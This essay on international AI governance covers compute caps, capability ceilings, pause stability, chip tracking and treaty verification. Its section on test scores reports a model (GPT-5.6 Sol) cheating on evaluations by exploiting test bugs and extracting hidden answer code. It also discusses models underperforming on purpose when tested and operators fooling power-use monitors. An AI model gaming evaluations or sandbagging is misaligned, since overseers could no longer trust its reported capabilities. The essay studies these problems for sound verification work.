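Defenders of caps on inputs such as compute can accept that developers would still benefit from winning the race, but argue that a slow race is much safer than a fast one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model from Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as they can handle AI more capable than any they have built. If AI progress becomes twice as fast, each generation of models has only half as long to help with safety research before a more capable one replaces it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that time still matters even if AI systems do nearly all the safety work.

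In Gan's model, an extra year of safety research at the usual level cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If developers learned nothing from that research, a slower race would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, and even companies acting together would have no reason to slow down.

Experts also disagree about whether a longer race is more stable between countries. In the same collection as Mueller, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before very capable AI arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals have and may miscalculate. A faster and more open race could therefore be safer. Miles Brundage in effect argues that speed is the problem, since competition already pushes companies to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's worry applies to any slowdown, whether it comes from a cap or a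 ceiling. Including inspections in the agreement would make it less serious, because each side would know more about the other than it does today.

The most ambitious reply is that a low enough compute cap puts superintelligence out of reach. Gan's model and the one by Armstrong and colleagues both assume that the goal is within reach. If nobody can build a superintelligence with the permitted compute, no company can get one by skipping safety tests, and the cap works like a ceiling on capabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bases its 10^24 FLOP limit on this idea.

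The cap removes the reason to race only if it blocks the prize rather than postponing it. At Gan's discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, a prize four years away is worth only 11 per cent less than one available today. Companies would still spend those four years looking for methods that need less compute, and the first to find one could win everything. The treaty therefore restricts research too. A later version of the same proposal calls the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warns that new methods could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist. Its designers also admit that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but they think racing would be worse.

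Aguirre proposes compute limits in Keep the Future Human, but he says that before signing an agreement, the United States and China must each decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence. This is close to Grace's argument, since a government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would not see it as a prize. A government that had not made this decision would have a reason to cheat under either kind of limit. If both governments had made it, they would mainly need reassurance about each other, and a compute cap could help by making it harder for either to change its mind quickly.

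## How long could each kind of limit last?

A government that abandons an agreement does less harm if the others have time to respond. Breakout time is how long a party that abandons an agreement, openly or in secret, would need to gain a decisive lead. The agreement is stable as long as its rivals can notice, decide what to do and restart their own programmes within the breakout time.

An agreement can weaken while everybody obeys it if breakout time falls. Suppose a breakout takes 12 months, inspectors usually discover one after nine, and a rival needs another month to restart. The rival then has two months to spare. If breakout time falls to eight months and the other times stay the same, the rival restarts two months too late.

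### How a pause becomes easier to break

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a pause between two rival countries. Both stop capability research but continue safety research and keep adding chips. As in the paper's main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. When the follower cheats, it advances through its own research and through diffusion (what it learns from the leader). Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month.

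If its own research ran at a constant speed, the follower would catch up after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is how many times as fast as the follower's own research diffusion is at the start. With Gan's values (δ = 0.106 and u of about 4.4), that is nearly 16 months. Growing compute and better models speed up the follower's research, which shortens the time to 12 months.

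That is how long a follower needs if it cheats on the first day. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. A follower that waits a year before cheating has four times as many chips, does research twice as fast, and needs only 8.6 months. After two years it needs 5.7 months, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

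Gan then asks when both countries would prefer the pause to a race. In arbitrary units, pausing together is worth 2.5 to each country and racing is worth 1. A country that cheats while its rival keeps pausing gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6. A country that catches its rival cheating would therefore resume racing, because 1 is better than 0.6, and the rival has reason to believe that it would.

If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability p, cheating is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 on average. This falls below 2.5 once p exceeds about 32 per cent. At the start of the pause, inspectors who took 31 months on average to find a secret programme would be fast enough, because they would have a 32 per cent chance of finding it within the first 12 months. When catch-up time halves, inspectors have to work twice as fast, which costs more.

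| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Average time in which inspectors must find a secret programme (months) | Value of pausing, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Their preference switches at month 18.9, when catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. Before then, cooperation is possible in the model but not guaranteed, because both countries will race if each expects the other to.

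If the follower also had to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors could verify it, the agreement would last until month 25.5 instead of 18.9, because pausing would be safer and so more valuable to both. Halving the cost of monitoring instead would extend the agreement to month 31.8. Gan's 36-month pause would then have only 4.2 months left, so the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up. Doing both would therefore not extend the agreement any further in a pause of that length.

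A two-year pause could still be very valuable, but in Gan's simulations its value depends on whether the first country to develop AI that surpasses human scientists also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If it does, and both countries comply, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent. If the other country's programme runs to completion instead, the chance after the pause is 79 per cent.

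### Why the date is uncertain

Gan chose the values in the game without evidence about how much governments care about survival or control, and modest changes to the values greatly affect how long the pause could last. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause could never begin. The pause would last only until month 10.9 if either a country needed two months to restart or compute doubled every three months instead of every six. If the leader expected to win 55 per cent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from pausing, and the agreement would last until month 10.8.

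The results also depend on how dangerous a race seems. When Gan replaces the game's risks with the much higher risks from his simulations, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that a leader who caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, so the threat of restarting would not deter the follower from cheating.

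Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself, which makes the agreement look weaker than it may be. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. A follower that cared only about reaching that level first would gain nothing by cheating.

A 32 per cent chance of detection makes cheating unattractive on average, but it may still be too low for a nervous government, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching it in time, inspectors would need to work six times as fast at the start of the pause. At Gan's prices, that would cost more than three times what either country gains by pausing.

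Month 18.9 is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast. The finding that breakout time shrinks is more robust, because it holds in every version of the model where breakout time starts above zero.

### Freezing capability without freezing chips

Gan's pause is in effect a capability ceiling at each country's current level, with no limit on chips. This kind of ceiling gets weaker as chips accumulate. If the countries also stopped adding chips, breakout time in the model would stay constant. In practice, researchers could still shorten it by finding better methods, but Gan's pause forbids this.

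A ceiling at one level for everyone has a further problem, because it lets the follower draw level with the leader. Any secret advance then puts the cheat ahead at once, and stability depends on how large a lead has to be before it is decisive. Suppose a decisive lead is as much progress as a full-speed programme would have made in the first 12 months if there had been no pause. After d months of pause, a breakout takes this many months:

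12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12))

The result is 12 months at the start, 7.0 months after one year, 3.9 months after two years and 2.0 months after three. After five years, the length of the pause in AI Futures Project's Plan A, it is about 16 days. Plan A would slow the growth of compute before its pause, so the result for that plan would be longer. Using Gan's figure for the burden of monitoring, an agreement between equals would last 12.4 months, but it could never begin if a six-month lead were decisive.

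Plan A's defenders expect much more time. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). According to his summary, AI Futures Project thinks that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The two estimates differ mainly because Gan assumes that a cheating country uses all its chips. In Plan A, foreign auditors watch the known data centres, so a secret project has only the hidden chips. Under Gan's square-root rule, a project with 1.5 per cent of the chips runs at about 12 per cent of full speed. By a rough calculation with Gan's figures, a project whose hidden stock never grew would need almost 12 years to match the first 12 months of progress in a full-speed programme.

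Tracking chips can therefore add years to breakout time, even if the number of chips keeps growing, but only when a government cheats in secret. A government that expelled the auditors could use all its chips again, and Gan's much shorter breakout times would apply.

### If only one country holds back

In Gan's model, a leader that stops alone can pause for only 12 months before the follower catches up. It can slow down for longer instead, but it needs to use about 0.85 per cent of its compute for capability research to stay ahead until it reaches AI that surpasses human scientists.

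The kind of limit makes a large difference here. If the follower races while the leader spends 5 per cent of its compute on capability research and 25 per cent on safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 41 per cent. But the rule that companies may use only older models for AI research raises it to 87 per cent, and a monthly limit on risk raises it to 97 per cent.

The rule on older models and the limit on risk slow the leader most when its AI is already very capable. The follower then catches up at the most dangerous stage, and in the model it learns about safety only half as fast. AI Futures Project prefers to gain time late, which therefore makes more sense when the rival is bound too. All these figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 86 per cent even under the 5 per cent limit.

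### What wears away a compute cap

A compute cap faces other threats besides better methods. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could make it impossible for governments to restrain AI at all, even if they all wanted to, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

He considers four of them reversible, including political influence by AI companies and governments' refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places nobody tracks. Countries might cause this by stockpiling chips before a ban or keeping them in military data centres that they won't let anyone inspect. The other five are almost impossible to reverse, including better methods and the creation of a dangerous model.

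Governments could destroy surplus chips if they were determined enough, but they can't make researchers everywhere forget a method.

A cap that covers only training would also stop working once a dangerous model exists. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, and training leaves many copies on different machines. Nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. So governments would have to monitor what people run on small clusters, which is much harder than monitoring large training runs.

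The same problem affects a capability ceiling that is too high. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a more harmful one. The expert-level AI systems at Plan A's ceiling would almost certainly meet that definition, so the ceiling could last only as long as governments controlled every copy of the models beneath it.

Barnett thinks nobody will recognise the point of no return in time, so he recommends acting early. For example, governments could encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, which would keep the chips in a few large data centres. He doesn't estimate when that point will come or how likely each development is, and his argument for caution would apply almost equally at any date. But better records of where chips are would help to enforce either kind of limit and would cost fairly little now.

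### Compute overhang and the threat to destroy it

A compute overhang is computing power that accumulates unused during a slowdown and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the slowdown ends. AI Futures Project acknowledges that this danger is greater under international agreements than under domestic rules, because the agreements can last longer and leave more compute unused.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tries to measure how dangerous a collapse of Plan A would be. Under the plan, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an explosive advance in AI about five times as fast. The advance would therefore be 25 times as fast if the deal collapsed in 2033 as it would have been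 in 2030, and about 600 times as fast if the deal collapsed in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that research needs more than compute. If an experiment takes a week, more chips won't necessarily shorten it. Gan's square-root rule also gives a smaller speedup, 10 times in 2033 and 100 times in 2040. At the 2040 rate, a year's progress would still take under four days, and few governments could agree on a response in that time.

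AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country can destroy the other's data centres if the other breaks the deal. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. The plan resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a strategy from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI. Plan A goes further, because countries would deliberately make their own data centres easy to destroy.

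The threat works only if the other side detects a violation and acts within days, perhaps hours. With more time, the violator might copy its new models elsewhere, disable the shutdown mechanism or send troops to defend its data centres. A third AI power would make enforcement harder. If China could reach Europe's data centres but the United States could not, for example, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

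Forethought worries most that the victim would decide not to carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence discourages a country from striking first, but carrying out this threat would require a first strike, and the rival would then destroy the attacker's data centres too. If China destroyed America's data centres and lost its own, both would fall back on chips stored since before the deal, and China would go from having about half as much compute as the United States to a tenth. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, and expect the same in return, which would wipe out much of both economies.

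This objection is strong, although a government convinced that the rival's AI would kill everyone might still act. Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck both economies before anyone could check it.

Forethought leans towards freezing the number of chips at first and letting methods improve slowly, because governments could easily add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones. However, methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and larger models with readable reasoning may be safer than smaller models without it. Hidden chips would also matter more if everyone else's stock stayed small. Even so, Forethought's proposed order seems sensible because it leaves both options open while governments learn whether they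 can detect cheating quickly.

### The day the limit ends

Suppose a country has a million AI chips when a four-year agreement begins. Without limits, it would double its stock every year. Its methods would also become three times as efficient every year, which is at the low end of published estimates. After four years, it would have 16 million chips, and its methods would be 81 times as efficient.

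| Limit | Chips on the last day | Do the best models improve during the agreement? | What developers can suddenly start using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | 16 million | Not beyond the ceiling | 16 times the chips, and methods up to 81 times as efficient |
| Cap on each training run, at a fiftieth of the earlier maximum | 16 million | Yes, once better methods make up for the cap | Training runs 800 times as large |
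| Freeze on the number of chips | 1 million | Yes, through better methods | Nothing |
| Ceiling and freeze together | 1 million | Not beyond the ceiling | Methods up to 81 times as efficient |

When the ceiling ends, 16 times as many chips would make research four times as fast by Gan's rule and about seven times as fast by AI Futures Project's estimate. A year's progress would then take three months by Gan's rule and less than two by AI Futures Project's estimate. Better methods could shorten this further, although an 81-fold improvement is probably too high an estimate, because developers who can't build more capable models would also find it harder to test new methods at full scale.

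A cap on each training run leaves just as many chips unused. The 800-fold jump comes from returning to the old maximum, which is 50 times the cap, and then using 16 times as many chips. A freeze on chips leaves none unused, so when it ends, growth can resume only as fast as factories deliver new ones. But models keep improving during the freeze, and they may become dangerous before it ends.

Combining the ceiling with the freeze would prevent both the stockpile of chips and the steady rise in capability, but it would still leave unused methods. Forethought warns that a cheater could adopt these methods almost at once, though it would have to train its new models on a million chips instead of 16 million.

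## Can compliance be checked?

In Gan's model of a pause, inspectors can take up to 31 months on average to find a secret programme at the start of the pause, but only 15 months two years later. Whether real inspectors could be that quick depends on what they are looking for. Inspectors can count chips, but they have to infer an AI model's capability from tests, and the same model can get very different results on the same test.

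### Following the chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes how governments could track each AI chip from manufacture onwards. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record new chips at those plants. Sellers would report each buyer, and the buyer would register the data centre that houses the chips. Inspectors would then visit the data centre, compare serial numbers with the register, and install cameras to show whether anybody moved a chip later.

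Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. Suppose an operator has secretly removed 1 per cent of the chips from a large data centre. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing, because 1 − 0.99^300 is about 0.95. This works as long as the operator can't fill the gaps before the inspectors reach them.

Chips that already exist are a bigger problem, because no central register recorded where they went. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the other 4.5 million are probably traceable too, which would leave roughly a million untraced. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the chips.

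A million chips is about 5 per cent of the total, over three times the share that AI Futures Project expects governments to miss under Plan A. Governments could do better than Epoch AI, which relies on public sources, because they have customs records, intelligence agencies and the power to demand answers. But the difference matters because a million H100s working together could reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest cap in any of the proposals described earlier, in about a month. This is a worst case, since the missing chips almost certainly belong to many owners.

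### Clusters too small to see

Governments would look for the missing chips with satellites and electricity records. AI chips produce a lot of heat, and the cooling equipment distinguishes a large data centre from an ordinary warehouse. The next table combines the power and cooling figures from *How to Catch a GPU* with the time each cluster would need for a training run, assuming the same speed per chip as earlier.

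| H100s | Power | What a satellite could see | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the size of building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 790 years |

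One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Small data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use about a tenth of a megawatt too. Somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough to visit, but between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt.

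These figures are for operators who aren't trying to hide. An operator could disguise the cooling or put the chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though a cluster near the top of that range would be hard to hide.

A cluster of 10,000 chips would take years to exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP, so inspectors who missed it at first could still find it in time. The same cluster could exceed MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

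If governments track every new chip, they only have to search for the chips that existed before the agreement. Those chips become a smaller share of the total as factories make more, unless the agreement also freezes production. People who know of a violation may also report it. Scher and Thiergart propose offering asylum to whistleblowers, and two of the eight proposals surveyed in *How to Catch a GPU* include tracking where AI researchers work. But a small cluster needs fewer staff, so fewer people could report it.

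### Telling training from ordinary use

Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out what they are being used for. Under existing rules, governments mostly rely on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the European Union, the United States nor the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical check on the training compute that developers report.

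Training a model and serving its customers both consist of basic arithmetic, so inspectors have to look for differences in the pattern of work. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates. When a model answers customers, a small group of chips can produce each answer alone and send out only text. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of this training attempting tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers.

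Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of dozens of possible checks. "High" means there is no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means some invention is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. The times below include both designing a check and introducing it.

| Check | Feasibility | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | High | Under 1 year | Misses chips that nobody declares |
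| Inspectors count chips on site | High | Under 1 year | Rivals must open their data centres |
| Limit on data passing between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | New training methods may need less data |
| Comparison of power use with recordings of permitted work | High | Under 2 years | The operator may corrupt the recording |
| Chips that report their own location | High | 2–4 years | Someone may extract a chip's secret key and fake its location |
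| Re-running samples of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years | Needs code, and a data centre that both sides trust |
| Tamper-proof processor attached to each chip (FlexHEG) | Medium | 2–5 years | Both sides must trust the new hardware |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these ratings, and they assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ansari is less optimistic about meters built into the chips. Chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. By then, chip-making might no longer be concentrated in so few places. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are generally the least mature.

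The limit on data is the most promising check for the near future. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The groups could still generate text for customers, but they would exchange updates too slowly to train a large model together. Inspectors wouldn't have to read any code. But the limit would also hamper services that send images or video, and researchers are already finding ways to train models over slower connections. A related proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would monitor the link between a whole cluster and the outside world.

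Monitoring power use has the best experimental evidence. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current while the chip answered requests or sat idle. A program learned the current patterns of this permitted work and raised an alarm when the current differed. When Kimpson hid 188 short bursts of training among the permitted work, the program detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It needed no examples of training. This matters because earlier programs that learned from such examples were right 97 to 98 per cent of the time but did much worse against some unfamiliar disguises.

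The original recording is the weak point. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record what permitted work looks like, the program treats training as permitted too. It then raises no alarm when it should, and the inspectors have no sign that anything is wrong. Kimpson tested only one chip running a very small model, and didn't test an operator who studied the detector and adjusted to it.

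False alarms would be another difficulty at full scale. The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but if that rate were typical, a million chips would produce more than 100,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips in one place raised them together. A large training run should set off alarms in this way, but a small one might not.

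Because the checks are imperfect, Scher and Thiergart propose combining them, which they call compute accounting. The operator shows what the chips were doing for enough of the time that the remainder is too little for a forbidden training run. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of their time over a month. The other 5 per cent is enough for about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is half of a 10^25 cap but five times MIRI's cap of 10^24. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for slightly more than 99 per cent of the time.

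Even in honest records, a training run can use more compute than it needs on paper, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that needs 10^25 FLOP on paper may use 1.5 × 10^25 in practice. A dishonest operator could overstate how many calculations it repeated and use the difference for something else.

### What a test score can prove

Checking compliance with a capability ceiling requires an upper bound on what a model can do, but a test score gives only a lower bound. A model that fails a problem might have solved it with better instructions, more time or better tools.

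GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how large the difference can be. It was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. Each test used a harness, the software that gives the model its task and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which let Astra keep only the notes it chose to write. The best score was 99.9 per cent with another harness, which also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations.

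The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Even with its reasoning setting off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the more generous harness, well above its best score in the standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect on the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

If a treaty set a ceiling of 80 per cent on this test, Astra would comply when tested with one harness and breach the treaty when tested with the other. ARC Prize considers both results valid, because the standard harness compares models under equal conditions and the other shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools. A treaty meant to prevent danger should probably use the higher score, since anyone misusing the model would choose the better tools. But comparisons between countries need equal conditions, and this is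 easy to get wrong. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

The scoring rules can matter even more than the harness. The evaluation group METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. It exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods, and in one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

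| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the results | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can measure reliably |

Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. If a treaty set a ceiling of 40 hours, Sol would be about seven months of progress below it under the scoring rule that gives 11.3 hours, and eleven months above it under the rule that gives 270. That gap of a year and a half is far larger than AI Futures Project's estimate of the American lead over China. Each side could choose the rule that suited it and accuse the other of bad faith.

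Neither rule is obviously right. Finding the answer in hidden code shows some skill at breaking into systems, which negotiators of a treaty on dangerous capabilities would want to measure, even though it doesn't show that a model can do the job. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other test results and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That approach seems reasonable, but it would be hard to turn into a treaty threshold.

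Developers currently try to get high scores on tests, and customers reward them for it. Under a ceiling, a developer close to the limit would want a low score, and could get one by leaving out a useful tool or training the model to do badly on the kind of question that inspectors ask. A model that recognises a test can also behave differently in it, and METR found that Sol often reasoned about the test environment. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced model isn't deliberately underperforming.

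Testers could reduce these problems by trying several harnesses, training the model further on the test material, and counting the best result. The parties could also set the ceiling well below the level they fear. Both measures would make the agreement safer but would also stop some harmless models.

Inspectors also need to know that they have tested the right model, because a developer could submit a weak version and use a strong one. Software can compare a digital fingerprint taken during the test with one taken from the model in use, but Scher and Thiergart thought making this secure would take one to four years. Inspectors can't test a model that nobody declares. Intelligence agencies might notice its effects on a country's economy or armed forces, but would have more trouble detecting it if the country used it only for AI research and cyberattacks. A capability ceiling therefore needs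 much of the same chip tracking as a compute cap.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Technical checks rely on instruments rather than access to a company's secrets, but many of those instruments don't exist yet. Governments that couldn't wait for them could send inspectors instead. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk through offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of every job run on the companies' chips, but they couldn't change anything.

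Choussat and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, point out that most AI companies already keep detailed logs, so giving inspectors access would be fairly simple. AI systems could search the logs for suspicious entries for people to follow up. To enforce a ban on AI systems designing their successors, for example, inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most compute and find out what each was for. They could also limit how long AI agents may work unsupervised, or check which skills a company was training a model to improve.

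Inspection would help enforce several limits that sensors can hardly check. The nine-month lag rule, for example, depends on which model wrote a piece of code, and a sensor on a power cable can't detect that. Inspection could also begin without any new technology. But inspectors can only read the logs of companies they know about, so Choussat and Khoja would still use chip sales, satellite images and electricity records to look for hidden projects.

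Embedded evaluators, a smaller version of the same idea, are outside experts who work within a company with roughly the access of an employee. Some companies have begun to allow this, but outside evaluators usually get much less access, as a METR staff member explains on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR sent companies a questionnaire for its report on the risk of losing control of AI, and had to justify each question in advance. It couldn't make open-ended requests, such as for a description of a company's whole training process. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove whatever they liked before publication. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors.

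An embedded evaluator can follow up on unexpected findings. Sol's bad behaviour partly reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model behaved perfectly, METR would want to know whether training had made it honest or only better at avoiding detection. No test of the finished model could settle that, so somebody would have to see how the company trained and monitored it. Evaluators have little experience with this method so far. In METR's first embedded exercise to look for weaknesses, one employee worked for three weeks and had to keep the results from his own manager.

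Independence also depends on the terms of access. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its report. METR changed no conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. A treaty would have to give inspectors the right to report a breach without the company's consent.

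The main objection to whole-lab inspection is that it would reveal a company's most valuable secrets to a rival. Arms control involves the same trade-off between verification and secrecy. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets already leak. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss discoveries on internal message boards, and foreign governments can bribe staff or break into networks. A country that tried to race ahead in secret would probably lose its methods to its rival anyway.

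The reply is persuasive about the direction of the leak but less so about its speed. In Gan's example, what the follower learns from the leader closes about a tenth of the gap each month. Inspectors who could read all the code might close much of the remaining gap in weeks. That would do little harm while both countries kept to a pause, but the follower could break out sooner. Inspectors might also notice weaknesses in a company's security that would help their government steal the model itself. The METR staff member on Planned Obsolescence accepts that complete openness about research would wipe out enormously valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead. They expect a more limited system based on outside auditors.

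Inspectors could expose less by living on site and having little contact with home. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that the two countries could jointly build an AI system to read the code and report only whether it broke the rules. But both countries would have to trust that system, and an AI company would be well placed to find ways to fool it.

Even with full access, somebody has to decide what the evidence means. A gap in the chip records may be a clerical error or the first sign of a secret project. A surprising experiment may be harmless or the start of forbidden research. In several of the failures that AI Futures Project imagines for Plan A, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies, or officials approve a risky model because they want their own project to succeed. Inspectors from a rival country are less likely to be so lenient, but they may see violations where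 there are none. An agreement could require a second opinion from a neutral body, or a fixed response to certain findings, such as switching off the chips while both sides investigate. This would reduce the influence of wishful thinking, although a fixed response to a false alarm could do harm.

### How soon a breach would show

The timings in this table are rough inferences from the methods above, since nobody has tried most of those methods against a government determined to cheat.

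| Limit | What inspectors observe | Who could do it | How soon a breach would probably show | Secrets the check exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on chips | Factory output, sales and chip counts | Foreign inspectors | At the next count for registered chips; perhaps never for a small hidden cluster | Size and location of data centres |
| Cap on each training run | Power use, data traffic and samples of declared work | Foreign inspectors with sensors, and a trusted data centre | Seconds to weeks at a monitored site; perhaps never at a hidden one | Little with sensors alone; code and models if inspectors re-run work |
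| Cap on research compute, or on its share | Job records and customer accounts | Auditors inside the company | At the next audit, perhaps months later | Research plans and customer lists |
| Waiting period or lag rule for AI research | Which models write code and run experiments | Embedded evaluators or foreign inspectors | Days to weeks with constant access to logs | Code and research methods |
| Ban on certain research | Code, experiments and the work of individual researchers | Foreign inspectors and whistleblowers | Perhaps never, if the experiments are small | Nearly everything |
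| Minimum interval between releases | Public releases | Anyone | The same day | None |
| Capability ceiling | Test scores during and after training | A testing agency with access to the model | Weeks after a test, if the model shows its full ability; perhaps never for an undeclared model | The model's abilities, and its internal workings if testers need them |
| Limit on risk | Training, safeguards and internal incidents | Embedded assessors | No definite date, because assessors may disagree | Nearly everything |

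## What does arms control show about which limits hold?

States have tried for a century to check whether their rivals were keeping to agreed limits on weapons. No weapon is much like a frontier AI model, which earns money for its owner and costs almost nothing to copy. But some limits in past treaties resemble those now proposed for AI. Governments have capped the size and number of weapons, set a threshold for their power, banned whole classes and monitored the materials that go into them.

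### Battleships and missile launchers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total weight of each navy's battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions no country could start building one for ten years. The five countries scrapped or cancelled dozens of large ships.

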